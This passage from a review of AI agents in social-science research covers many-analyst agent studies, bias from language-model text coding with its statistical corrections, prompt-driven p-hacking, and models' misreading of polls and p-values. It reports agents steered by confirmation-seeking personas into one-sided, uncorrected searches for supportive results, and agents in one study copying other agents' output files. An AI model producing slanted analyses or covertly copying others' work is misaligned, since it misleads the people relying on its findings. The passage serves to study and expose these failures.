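Some of these differences would produce a larger gap even if the agents behaved identically. Comparing two opposed personas combines the effects of both. If the two effects were equally strong, comparing one persona with a neutral agent would show a gap of only 0.010. Comparing selected regressions also includes the effect of the agent's final choice, which an average over all regressions mostly hides. But selection explains only part of the gap, because the averages had already diverged by the tenth round.

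The order of work probably matters most. In the first round, before the personas had seen any results, Miao and colleagues also found almost no gap. An agent that writes its plan before seeing results and then follows it has little opportunity to react to results that go against its stated belief. If so, both experiments suggest that a stated belief has little effect until the agent can see which choices favour it.

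Newer models may also be harder to influence, since Gunsilius and colleagues could steer Sonnet 4.6 with such personas but not Sonnet 5.5. However, Miao and colleagues found similar gaps with GPT-5.4, the version just before GPT-5.5, which showed no change in the other study. The model may have improved suddenly between those two versions, but the different working procedures are a simpler explanation.

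Neither team tested the same model and persona with and without a binding plan, which would settle this. Two other results remain unexplained. The confirmatory instruction greatly changed Claude Code's verdicts but hardly affected Codex's, although both received the same wording. The agents that saw their results reproduced the human split between stocks and flows, while the methods of those that planned first changed in ways that did not resemble the human pattern.

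### Beliefs and instructions in 4,946 runs

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) tested the difference between a belief and an instruction on a larger scale. They ran agents 4,946 times on three datasets, using two Claude models (Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5) and two Qwen models. The first dataset came from an earlier many-analysts study of whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The second came from a randomised trial of whether AI help makes programmers slower. The third came from a long-running US election survey and was used to study television news and political views.

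The researchers had every agent estimate the same quantity, so disagreement could not come from answering different questions. The estimates in the election survey still ranged from negative to positive, so Engzell's objection cannot account for all the disagreement in studies of this kind.

Each agent had one of five personas. The first was neutral, the second suspected that the hypothesis was false, and the third was confident that it was true. The fourth had to search exhaustively for the strongest defensible evidence for the hypothesis, using one-sided tests and not correcting for the number of attempts. The fifth had the same instructions, plus a demand in capital letters to maximise the evidence by any means.

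The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the most extreme confirmation-seeking persona than with the sceptical one, depending on the dataset. The sceptical and confident personas differed only modestly, so most of the increase came from the instruction to search for confirmation. An AI auditor rejected a third of all runs, including more than half of those by the confirmation-seeking personas, but the results of the remaining runs still differed by persona.

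The largest gap, 66 points, was in the randomised trial, even though trials usually leave analysts few choices. Randomisation does not prevent an analyst from defining new subgroups, transforming outcomes or removing extreme values, and the confirmation-seeking prompts allowed all three. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the size of the gap also depends on how strong the real effect is. When the data clearly support a hypothesis, even a sceptical agent will usually report that they do, so a biased prompt makes little difference.

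In the trial and the football data, agents given confirmation-seeking personas also reported smaller p-values, so their statistical results changed along with their verdicts. The stability of Claude Code's estimates in the immigration study therefore does not hold for agents in general. A reader needs to check the regressions and the verdict separately, because a prompt can change either one.

Bertran and colleagues point out that the weak effect of belief matches the original human studies, including the one with 73 teams, where stated beliefs had little association with results. But the reanalysis of the same 73 teams found that prior views did matter. So the human evidence on this point is no more settled than the evidence on agents, and it depends on how the analyst groups the teams and measures their views.

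### Market data and 164 human teams

The largest human comparison is #fincap, a finance project reported in *Non-Standard Errors*. Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues had 164 teams test six hypotheses about how a futures market had changed over time. They called the variation between teams "non-standard error" and found that it was about as large as the ordinary standard error.

In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave a similar task to 150 Claude Code agents, 100 running Sonnet 4.6 and 50 running Opus 4.6. The agents analysed ten years of trading in a large US stock fund. Their later paper, *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), describes the results in more detail.

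The agents disagreed widely, mostly because of a few choices. When asked how trading volume had changed, agents that counted dollars found an increase of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a decrease of 4.6%. Both can be right because the price per share rose over the decade. The choice between dollars and shares explained 95% of the variation between agents. The middle half of all estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points, but at most 0.25 among agents that made the same choice.

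Some of the decisive choices were much less visible. One way to measure market efficiency is to calculate how strongly each price change predicts the next. Agents that kept the sign of this correlation found a decline of 0.6% a year, while those that used its absolute value found an increase of 1.6%. The difference is one function in the code, and a policy analyst who read the report would probably not notice it.

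*AI "Errors"* (Huang, Menkveld and Yu, 2026) compares agents with the human teams more directly, because the agents tested the original six hypotheses on the original data. GPT-5.2 wrote the analysis code 158 times. The trading data were confidential, so the model was given only a description of them, and a local computer ran the code and returned any error messages.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the AI estimates were less spread out than the human ones. The difference is clearest in the extreme results, most of which the AI avoided. The range from the 10th to the 90th percentile was narrower for the AI on five of the six hypotheses, and on one of them it was 11.5 percentage points, compared with 248.5 for the human teams. The middle half of the AI estimates was narrower on only three hypotheses, about equal on one and wider on two, so typical AI runs did not always agree more closely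 than typical human teams did.

On the more complex hypotheses, the AI estimates also centred on different values from the human teams' estimates. This was mainly because the model usually measured change over time by fitting a straight trend line, while many human teams averaged the percentage changes from one period to the next. The model also rarely removed outliers or excluded the opening and closing minutes of trading, which a fair number of human teams did.

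Menkveld (2026) puts "errors" in quotation marks in its title because the term means only a departure from what human teams did, which is a useful comparison but not a set of correct answers. Some of these departures were improvements. The human estimates include changes below −100,000%, which the AI never produced, and Menkveld describes this as a benevolent kind of AI error that removes a human bias. Averaging percentage changes can produce such numbers when a starting value is close to zero.

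### What a single run hides, and what agreement leaves open

A person who delegates an analysis normally sees one run, with one estimate and one standard error. The standard error reflects only sampling uncertainty, so it can be small even when another reasonable analysis would give the opposite answer. In Gao and Xiao's study, the middle half of the agents' estimates spanned 0.6 to 15 times a typical agent's standard error, depending on the hypothesis. Miao and colleagues found that the central 95% of estimates from all the immigration regressions that passed review spanned a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval.

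More runs make this variation visible, but they can also create false confidence when they agree. Each run's estimate can be written as

estimate = true value + shared error + the run's own error.

Averaging many runs reduces the errors specific to each run but not the errors they share. Suppose every run makes the same mistake, which adds 2 percentage points to the estimate, and the runs' own errors have a standard deviation of 1 point. The average of 100 runs will have a standard error of 0.1 points, because 1/√100 = 0.1, but it will still be about 2 points too high. The spread between runs does not reveal the shared error, which moves every estimate by the same amount.

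Agents running the same model often choose the same methods. When Gao and Xiao asked about market efficiency, all 50 Opus agents chose one measure, and 87% of the Sonnet agents chose another. All 150 agents estimated change with a trend line, whereas 58% of the human teams in #fincap had used relative changes. The wording of the instructions may have encouraged the trend line. In a separate check, 34 of 35 Codex agents measured trading volume in shares. Someone who ran only Codex would have found near-unanimous agreement that volume had fallen, with no sign that most Claude agents had found a rise.

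Agreement between different companies' models is better evidence, because they tend to analyse data differently. The Claude and Codex agents both estimated that the quoted spread, the gap between buying and selling prices, had narrowed by 6.2% a year. Their estimates probably matched because there was little doubt about how to measure the spread. But models from two companies can still have learned the same convention from the same textbooks.

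Agents can also agree because they copy each other. In early trials by Gao and Xiao, agents found and copied other agents' output files, so the researchers had to isolate them. In the main experiment, written reviews from other AI agents barely changed the spread, whereas feedback from colleagues had reduced it among the human teams. After the agents read the five highest-rated reports, the spread fell by 80% to 99% within the measures they converged on. On trading volume, however, 87% of the agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. This suggests that they were copying the reports, because a better argument would have moved most of them in the same direction.

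Detailed instructions also make estimates vary less between runs. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the written specification of one human team from the football study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's. This is evidence that the team had described its analysis well enough for others to repeat it. If the specification had left out an important variable, the agents would probably have agreed just as closely on a wrong answer.

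## Text coding by language models and the errors it passes into statistics

Social scientists often study text, such as speeches, news stories and open-ended survey answers. To use these texts in a regression, they first have to turn each one into a number, for example 1 if a speech attacks an opponent and 0 if it does not. Researchers call this text coding or annotation. Research assistants traditionally did it by following a codebook, a set of written definitions and rules. A researcher can now put the codebook in a prompt and have a language model label every text. The labels then become a variable in the regression, and a coding agent can do both the labeling and the regression in one run.

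Researchers usually check the labels against a human-coded sample and report the accuracy, which is the share of texts the model labelled correctly. High accuracy does not guarantee a correct regression, because the result also depends on which texts the model got wrong.

### A gap that does not exist

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether local newspapers report more problems with ballots in counties that vote by post. She has 10,000 election stories from counties with polling stations and 10,000 from counties with postal voting. In both groups, 20% of the stories report a problem, and the language model coding them catches 90% of these. It also wrongly flags 5% of the remaining stories from polling-station counties and 10% of those from postal counties, perhaps because stories about postal voting often mention late ballots just to explain the rules.

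The measured rate in each group is

(true rate × share of true cases caught) + ((1 − true rate) × share of other texts wrongly flagged).

For the polling-station counties this gives 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 22%, and for the postal counties 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 26%. The model labelled 92% of the stories correctly, yet the researcher finds a gap of 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 2.8 to 5.2) when the true gap is zero. Adding more stories would narrow the interval but not correct the estimate.

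If the model had wrongly flagged 5% of the other stories in both groups, the measured gap would also have been zero. A real gap of 4 points would have shrunk to 3.4, because equal error rates multiply the gap by 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. Equal error rates weaken an effect, but unequal ones can create, hide or reverse it, even if the errors cancel out overall. In an example from *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a model scores half the sample slightly too high and the other half too low by the same amount. The average error is zero, but the estimated difference between the halves is wrong by twice that amount.

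In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated a study of whether a new drug causes an adverse event, with three imaginary annotators reading the patients' notes. The true effect was a logistic regression coefficient of 1.0.

| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Mostly missed events among treated patients | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Mostly missed events among untreated patients | 93.8% | 1.43 |

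The least accurate annotator produced the estimate closest to the truth, and the two accurate ones were wrong in opposite directions. Confidence intervals do not account for labeling errors, because they are calculated as if the labels were correct. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) reports a simulation in which labels with 90% accuracy produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time.

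The label can also be the explanatory variable, as when a model identifies members of a group from job profiles and a regression then compares pay. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes LinkedIn data in which the model tended to miss the better-paid members of the group, which accounted for all of the bias. Checking only the people the model flagged would not have revealed these omissions.

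### Changing the model changes the finding

Yang and Wang also replaced the human labels in two published studies with labels from language models. The first study was a randomised trial of a literacy programme, in which trained raters scored children's essays and their scores gave an estimated effect of 0.44. When eight language models scored the same essays, the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. All eight showed a significant benefit, but the largest was 84% higher than the smallest, a difference that would matter to a ministry comparing costs and benefits. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores did not give the estimate closest to the original.

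The second study found that Russian state television credited domestic officials with good economic news and blamed outside forces for bad news. Labels from some models reproduced this pattern, but labels from others suggested that officials were more likely to be blamed for bad news.

Labels from newer models can still reverse the sign of a regression coefficient. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, tested five models, including GPT-5.5, each with and without labelled examples in the prompt. One task was to label tweets by members of the US Congress as civil or uncivil, so that a regression could compare the parties. The coefficient for Republicans was negative with human labels, but with labels from the prompted models it was positive in all ten cases and statistically significant in eight.

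In the other two tasks, on foreign threats in news articles and negative political advertising, labels from the best models gave nearly the same coefficient as human labels. The tweets were hard to label, and the weakest setup mislabelled 48% of them. But a researcher who has only model labels cannot tell whether her task is like the tweets or like the other two.

Taking a majority vote among models would not have solved the problem. On the tweets, pairs of the five best setups shared an average of 52% of their combined errors, when 13% would be expected if the errors were independent. All five mislabelled the same 298 tweets, about a tenth of the total. RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model that Timoneda and Vallejo Vera trained on human-labelled tweets, made different mistakes and closely matched the human result.

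### 2,361 hypotheses

The largest test is by Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They collected 37 annotation tasks from 21 datasets and had 18 models produce 13 million labels, using at least five prompts per task. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos. They ran the regression for each hypothesis once with human labels and again with each set of model labels. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model labels changed whether the result was significant or reversed the sign of a significant result.

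Conclusions based on model labels were wrong about 31% of the time with the best models and 50% with the smallest. Labels from GPT-4o, the best of the 18 models, produced a significant effect in 26% of the cases where human labels showed none. Where human labels did show an effect, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. The overall 31% is the average of the error rates for these two kinds of case, 26% and 36%. Missed effects were the most common error, but the false positive rate was also far above the usual 5%.

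More accurate labelling generally led to fewer wrong conclusions, but in one task a model with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 93% still led to wrong conclusions half the time. Prompt wording explained almost none of the variation in risk. Error rates were highest for results close to the significance threshold, approaching 70%.

Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. A p-value that moves from 0.04 to 0.06 counts as a wrong conclusion, although the evidence has barely changed. About half the hypotheses came from splitting texts by keyword, not from questions researchers had asked. However, the team removed texts on which human coders disagreed, which probably made the labelling easier than in ordinary research. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are out of date. The congressional tweets show that newer models still cause these errors,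 but three tasks are too few to provide a new overall rate.

Baumann and colleagues also tested how far a dishonest researcher could p-hack by trying every model and prompt and keeping the most convenient labels, instead of varying the regression model. At least one combination produced a significant effect for 94% of the hypotheses where human labels showed none, and for about 70% when the researcher used only the seven best models. For real effects, at least one combination hid the effect in 98% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68%.

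Human labels gave the best protection against these errors. With 100 randomly chosen human labels and no model labels, the false positive rate was around 10%, compared with 30% to 38% for model labels without a statistical correction. With 1,000 human labels alone, about 20% of all conclusions were wrong, fewer than with any method that used a model. This comparison favours the human labels, because 1,000 texts could be as much as 70% of a dataset, and conclusions were checked against those from human labels for the whole dataset. In a collection of a million news stories, a researcher using only 1,000 human labels would miss many more of the smaller effects.

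### Correcting the estimate with human labels

A researcher can keep the model's labels and use a small human-coded sample to remove their bias. She has the model label every text, draws a random subsample for people to code, and calculates

corrected rate = mean of model labels over all texts + mean of (human label − model label) in the subsample.

In the postal counties, the model's labels give a rate of 26%. Suppose people code a random sample of 200 of those stories and find that 40 report a problem, while the model flagged 52 of the same 200. The mean difference is (40 − 52) / 200 = −6 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 20%, which is the true rate. The correction works for any pattern of model errors, because the average error in a random subsample is an unbiased estimate of the average error in the full collection. Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference.

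Egami and colleagues extended the same idea to regressions with a method called design-based supervised learning. A model predicts a label for each text. If a person has also coded the text, the method adds to the prediction the difference between the human and predicted labels, divided by the probability that the text was chosen for coding. When people code 100 texts out of 10,000, that probability is 0.01, so each difference is multiplied by 100 because each coded text represents 100 texts. The researcher then runs the regression on these adjusted values.

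The correction makes the estimate less precise. These are the results for the newspaper example if people code 200 stories from each group:

| Labels used | Average estimated gap | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Model only, 20,000 stories | 4 points | ±1.2 points |
| Human only, 400 stories | 0 points | ±7.8 points |
| Model labels corrected with 400 human ones | 0 points | ±5.5 points |

The corrected estimate is right on average, but its margin of error is more than four times as wide as that of the misleading estimate. This design would detect a real gap of 4 points only about 30% of the time. Baumann and colleagues found the same trade-off in their data, where corrections reduced false positives but raised the share of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

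The model's labels are more useful the better they predict the human ones. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that the number of human labels needed falls by about R², the share of the variation in human labels that the model's labels explain. A study that would have needed 1,000 human labels needs about 400 if R² is 0.6, but still needs nearly all 1,000 if R² is close to zero.

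A poor model can make the estimate less precise than human labels alone would, because the differences between human and model labels then vary more than the human labels do. This happened with the congressional tweets. When Timoneda and Vallejo Vera used only human labels for a tenth of the tweets, the confidence interval was 25 percentage points wide. Adding corrected model labels widened it to 30 points with the best model and 46 with the worst. Combining three models brought it back to about 25 points, so the models added almost no precision in this task.

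Researchers can limit the effect of labelling errors by giving the model's labels less weight when they predict poorly. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the corrected estimate, with the right weight, is at least as precise as one from human labels alone. But researchers have to estimate that weight from the same small sample of human labels, and *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports only marginal gains when model and human judgements were weakly correlated. According to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), keeping the model's probabilities, such as "70% likely to be uncivil", can also give a more precise estimate than rounding them to labels such as "uncivil".

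The correction fails if the subsample is not random. A researcher who codes only the newest, easiest or most ambiguous texts will measure the model's errors on those texts and apply the result to all the others. The same problem arises if she codes stories from 2024 and applies the correction to stories from 2026. The correction also moves the estimate towards the human coders' decisions, so if they misunderstood the codebook, the corrected estimate will include their mistake.

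*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) proposes a method for cases where human labels are too expensive. It infers error rates from the pattern of agreement among three or more imperfect labellers, such as different language models. The method assumes that the labellers' errors are independent after accounting for measured features of the text, so the models can all tend to mislabel the same texts if those features explain why. The large overlap on the congressional tweets suggests that this assumption needs careful testing, and the paper provides diagnostics for it.

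### Committing to a model that does not exist yet

Neither correction stops a researcher from trying many prompts and reporting the one she likes. The usual remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publicly commit to a hypothesis and an analysis before they collect the data. It works poorly for text coding by language models, because a researcher can privately run an existing model on her texts, find a prompt that gives the result she wants, and then preregister that prompt.

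*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, June 2026) proposes preregistering an analysis to run on a model that hasn't been released yet. The researcher develops the procedure on current models, then registers the prompt, settings, statistical test, rules for invalid answers, and criteria for which future models qualify, for example company, price and minimum benchmark score. She then runs the analysis on the first qualifying model released after registration. She can't have tuned the prompt to that model, and a prompt that gives a false result with one model often doesn't with the next.

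They tested the idea on two tasks with known answers, using 20 models and 11 combinations of prompt and settings. In the first task, the models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by AI, and none should have been AI-written. In the second, they read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day was lower in calories, which was the second day in about half the pairs. A combination counted as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day as lower in at least 53% of the pairs.

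In the review task, 17 of the 23 hacks (74%) failed on the next model, as did 32 of the 44 (73%) in the diary task. Thomas and colleagues preregistered their own experiment in March 2026. The first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later, and six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on it. When the researchers built a real effect into the diary data, the next model detected it about as often as a repeat run of the same model did.

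The diary result is weaker evidence than it looks because the threshold for counting a result as a hack was so low. With 100 pairs, a result must reach 59% to be statistically significant in a one-sided test, and only two of the 44 hacks did. About a quarter of all the diary results passed 53%, so a 27% carry-over rate is roughly what we would expect if success on one model were unrelated to success on the next. This fits the idea that a new model gives an independent result, but it does not show how the method would perform against a prompt that strongly biases every model.

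The wait for the next model release is short, with a median of about ten days from a random registration date. Writing the eligibility rule is harder, since companies rename and discontinue models and the first one to qualify may be poor at the task. A researcher could also register many prompts in private and publish only the one that worked. Waiting for a newer model without committing to a procedure would not be enough, because four of the six models released after the registration still allowed at least one hack.

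Preregistration also doesn't prevent errors that models share. All ten sets of labels for the congressional tweets gave the wrong sign, so a preregistered analysis using the next model might well have done the same. People would still have to code a random sample of the tweets to find that error.

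## Tests of how models read polls and statistical uncertainty

An analyst who asks an agent about public opinion often has only a published poll to give it, not a dataset. The agent then has little to calculate, but it must work out what conclusions the poll's numbers can support. Much of the information it needs for this is in the pollster's methodology note.

### What a 3-point lead can support

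Suppose a state is voting on universal postal voting, and a poll of 1,000 likely voters finds 48% in favour and 45% against. The margin of error that pollsters usually publish applies to one side's share. For the 48%, it is 1.96 × √(0.48 × 0.52 / 1,000), or about 3.1 percentage points.

The lead has a wider margin, because a respondent who switches sides lowers one share and raises the other. For two shares a and b and n respondents, *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls* (2026) gives the variance of the lead as

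(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + 2ab) / n.

The paper states this for a two-candidate race, but it also holds when some respondents are undecided. Here the standard error is 3.05 points and the 95% margin of error is about 6 points, so the interval for the lead runs from about −3 to 9 points.

This assumes a simple random sample. But some groups answer polls more often than others, and pollsters weight the answers to correct for it. Suppose 60% of respondents have a degree but only 40% of voters do. Graduates favour the measure by 54% to 42%, and everyone else opposes it by 47% to 44%. The unweighted result is 50% in favour and 44% opposed, a 6-point lead. Weighting each group by its share of voters gives the published 48% and 45%.

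Weighting usually makes a poll's estimates less precise. The design effect is the factor by which weighting and other features of the sample increase the variance, so a design effect of 1.5 multiplies every margin of error by √1.5, or about 1.22. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a real poll of 1,000 US adults, has a published margin of 3.4 points. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 3.1 points, which implies a design effect of about 1.2.

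| Quantity | Margin, simple random sample | Margin, design effect of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Share in favour (48%) | ±3.1 points | ±3.8 points |
| Lead (3 points) | ±6.0 points | ±7.3 points |
| Lead among 120 respondents under 30 | ±17.2 points | ±21.1 points |
| Change in the lead between two such polls | ±8.4 points | ±10.3 points |

None of these margins accounts for the pollster's other choices. One pollster may count as a likely voter anyone who says they will vote, while another counts only people who voted last time. A question about "mailing every voter a ballot" may get more support than one about "replacing polling stations". Such choices can make two pollsters' results differ by several points on the same day, and larger samples would not reduce that difference.

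The poll is still some evidence that supporters are ahead, despite its wide margin of error. If sampling error were the only source of error and the analyst knew nothing else about the race, the chance that supporters were really ahead would be about 84%, or 79% with the design effect.

An agent could misread this poll in several ways:

- It could call the lead significant. This is especially easy with a lead of 4 points, which exceeds the published 3.1-point margin but not the 6-point margin that applies to a lead.
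- It could report that voters are evenly divided because the lead is not significant.
- It could announce that voters under 30 back the measure by 12 points, from 120 respondents.
- It could find a different pollster's survey a week later, with 45% in favour and 48% against, and write that support is collapsing. The lead has moved by 6 points, which is within the margin for a change even if both pollsters used identical methods.
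- It could recompute the result from the raw file, ignore the weights and double the lead.

No published study appears to have tested how well agents read current polls when given the polls with their methodology notes. The nearest tests cover p-values, official survey data and general questions about elections.

### Either side of 0.05

McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, tested whether models treat significant and non-significant results as categorically different. One question described a trial in which 52% of patients recovered on drug A and 44% on drug B. The possible answers were that a new patient would be more likely, less likely or equally likely to recover on A, or that this "cannot be determined". The researchers changed only the p-value and asked each version 100 times.

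All the ChatGPT models, and most of the Gemini and Claude models, chose drug A more often when the p-value was 0.049 than when it was 0.051. The evidence in the two cases is almost identical. With no prior information about the drugs, the probability that A is better is 1 minus half the p-value, which is 97.55% for a p-value of 0.049 and 97.45% for 0.051. The same formula gives the 84% for the postal-voting poll, whose lead has a p-value of about 0.33.

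Caution about single trials does not explain why the models' answers changed at 0.05. Someone who thought "cannot be determined" was a reasonable answer about any single trial would give it at both p-values.

Another question needed no statistical inference. Cancer patients in one group had lived an average of 8.2 months after diagnosis and those in the other 7.5 months, and the models had to pick the most accurate summary. When the options did not say they referred only to the patients in the study, Claude 3 Sonnet answered in 1,566 of 3,000 trials that the averages were no different, and GPT-4o did so in 110. The equivalent mistake with the poll would be to say that respondents split evenly when 480 said yes and 450 said no.

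McShane and colleagues then added guidance from the American Statistical Association to the prompt, including its principle that conclusions should not rest only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. This did not fix the problem and arguably made it worse. They suspect that the models gave p-values and thresholds more weight because the prompt mentioned them. Some models did better when asked which drug they would recommend. GPT-4, for example, answered that question well, although it had changed its answer at the threshold when asked to predict a patient's recovery. Human researchers had shown a similar pattern in earlier studies with the same questions.

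The researchers ran the main test on 12 models in August and September 2024. They later added o3-mini, an early reasoning model, which also switched its answers at 0.05 on the prediction and recommendation questions. All of these models are now far out of date. A rerun on current models would be cheap, but no one seems to have published one.

Later evidence is indirect. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on introductory statistics and found that they used much the same concepts but differed in how reliably they applied them. That is consistent with a model defining a p-value correctly but still misreading one, though the test was not about thresholds. The model in Balani and Panda's experiment made a related error when it took an inconclusive null result as evidence of no effect.

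When a model compares many subgroups, some differences are likely to look significant by chance, which is known as the multiple comparisons problem. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski gave Claude a simulated dataset of 100 people with five demographic characteristics and six behaviours, all random noise. Claude reported that people with no formal education had nearly 2.5 times as many leisure activities as those with undergraduate degrees, with a p-value of 0.007. The data allowed at least 30 comparisons, so at least one small p-value was likely. The same risk applies when a poll is broken down by age, region and education. The demonstration is undated, and a single example can't show how often models make this error.

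### Weights, missing values and pooled waves

An agent working from individual survey responses, or microdata, has to find the right weight before it can calculate a valid population figure. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LongDA* with 17 US national surveys, mostly about health, work, education and public finances. None was an opinion poll. Before writing code, the agents had to find the relevant variables, population and weights in documentation that averaged 263,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). The answers to the 505 questions came from the government's own reports, which the agents could not see.

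GPT-5 answered 69% of the questions correctly, DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 53% and GPT-OSS-120B answered 12%. GPT-5 gave no validly formatted answer to 9% of the questions, which explains part of its shortfall. Setting it to reason for longer made no difference, but removing its keyword search tool lowered its score to 58%. The main difficulty was finding the right information in the documentation, and newer models may be better at this.

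The test was too lenient to show whether an agent would get a close poll right. It accepted any number within 5% of the correct one, or within 1 unit if that was larger. For a share of 48%, the tolerance was 2.4 percentage points. The unweighted figures in the postal-voting example, 50% and 44%, would both pass, although they double the lead. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the test also had no questions about standard errors or confidence intervals. An agent could therefore get full marks without knowing whether any difference it reported was larger than sampling error.

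*Trusting your LLM* (Dotter and Shao, 2026), a paper from the policy research firm Mathematica, tested models on 35 tasks using microdata from the American Community Survey, a large government survey of US households. The tasks included weighted population estimates and causal analyses. Models without the data or the ability to run code made large errors. With both, they got 75% to 92% of the descriptive tasks right, according to an article about the same work (Nigenda, Dotter and Burns, 2026). ChatGPT 5.1 got all the causal tasks right but missed some of the population estimates, which look simpler. Poorly labelled variables lowered accuracy for every model. The tasks again used official statistics, not polls. Mathematica sells help with adopting AI.

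These tasks had one correct answer, unlike the election-survey question on which Bertran and colleagues' agents disagreed even about the direction of the effect.

An agent can also change a finding by mishandling missing-value codes, like the 999,996 in the immigration study's income variable. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (Nixon, Wright and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents prepare data from Next Steps, a study that has surveyed the same people in England at intervals between the ages of 14 and 32. It used small open-weight models that can run on a researcher's own computer, because data agreements often forbid sending individual responses to a cloud service.

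The best model, Gemma 4 31B, correctly produced 86% of the 102 variables, and its data gave the right coefficients in all six regressions the researchers ran as a check. The weakest model to produce usable output, Ministral 3 14B, coded some missing incomes as 1 instead of −1. In its data, people in paid work at 19 earned £10.60 more at 32 than others did, instead of £38.64 less. The script ran without warnings and the variables looked normal, so the researchers found the error only by comparing the file cell by cell with one prepared by people.

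Missing values accounted for much of the remaining error even in the better models. When Nixon and colleagues left them out of the comparison, Gemma's share of correct variables rose from 86% to 94%. Combining survey waves was also difficult, because questions and answer categories changed over time. No model ever fully completed the housing variable, although the prompt spelled out the steps. An agent pooling several polls faces the same task if one pollster uses code 3 for "undecided" and another uses it for "won't vote". The strongest models of late 2026 would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but Nixon and colleagues did not test them.

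Expert guidance may work better when it concerns the particular data. *Pragmatics* describes a test in which a model answered 39 queries about US Census data unaided, with passages retrieved from the methodology documents, or with 36 short expert judgements drawn from the same documents. The expert judgements greatly improved the model's advice. In the test by McShane and colleagues, the guidance that failed was a set of general principles. That could explain the difference, though the models and tasks also differed. For a poll, an equivalent expert judgement would be that 120 respondents are too few to show which side young voters favour.

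*A Pilot Test of AI Coding of Open-Ended Survey Responses*, by the polling firm Langer Research, found that AI performed poorly compared with human coders at sorting respondents' own words into categories. The study is undated and limited in scope, and it tests a step in producing poll results rather than an agent's ability to read them.

### Questions about elections

Audits of chatbots before the 2026 US midterms mostly asked about voting rules or the news. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) collected 2,400 answers from six models in June 2026 about voting procedures and disputed claims about election administration. On the ordinary procedural questions in English, 71% of answers were accurate and complete, ranging from 61% for Meta's Muse Spark to 89% for GPT-5.5. Another 12% were outdated or wrong, and the rest left out something a voter would need.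 DeepSeek V4 Pro used information from past elections in 20% of its answers. The audit did not test polls, but an agent with the same weakness might present an old poll as current.

States United's *AI and Elections* examined nearly 1,000 answers about voting from ChatGPT and Google AI and found them incomplete and inconsistent. A study by Forum AI covered more than 3,100 questions about the news in general. In that study, nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The study's 90% failure rate combines accuracy with bias and choice of sources, so it is not the share of false answers. Bloomberg's report gives no separate result for polls.

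*Polistemics* (2026) tested three models on political information from the 2025 German and Dutch elections. The models conveyed clear evidence reliably but failed when evidence was absent, vague or contradictory, and their errors changed with party labels and the language of the answer. Polls often disagree, and an agent summarising five that point in different directions might fail in a similar way, but the study did not include that task.

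Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, asked six current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, five questions about the midterms, including which party would win the Senate. The models used the same ten search results each time. Hagar measured which sources they cited, but not whether they read polls correctly. The GPT models cited about three of the ten sources per answer, and the Claude models cited about seven.

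In some runs, the model also received a one-sentence memory about the user. A memory that the user liked a particular publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three citations. A memory that the user was a Republican shifted the first three citations to the right, by about as much as replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. If pollsters or the outlets that report their polls differ consistently, an agent that selects sources this way could give two users different pictures of the same race even if it read every poll correctly.

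Only one of these studies compared models' numbers with real polls, and it tested prediction. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) used answers that an earlier project, *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), collected during the 2024 US presidential campaign by asking models to predict what percentage of voters would choose each answer to an exit poll question. The models overstated how favourably voters saw Kamala Harris by 10% to 40% compared with five real polls. These models are now old, and they were not given the polls. But an agent that fails to find a current poll can still predict a plausible percentage, and a reader could mistake it for a polling result unless the report names the pollster, the dates and the sample.

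## Audits of studies that an agent carried out from start to finish

Most tests of agents cover one stage of research, such as finding papers or writing a regression. Anyone who hands an agent a whole study also depends on the stages fitting together. To check that they do, an auditor has to review the finished study's data, code and text, and ideally redo the work. Straus and Hall (2026), in *How Accurately Did Claude Code Replicate and Extend A Published Political Science Paper?*, did this for a real study of universal postal voting.

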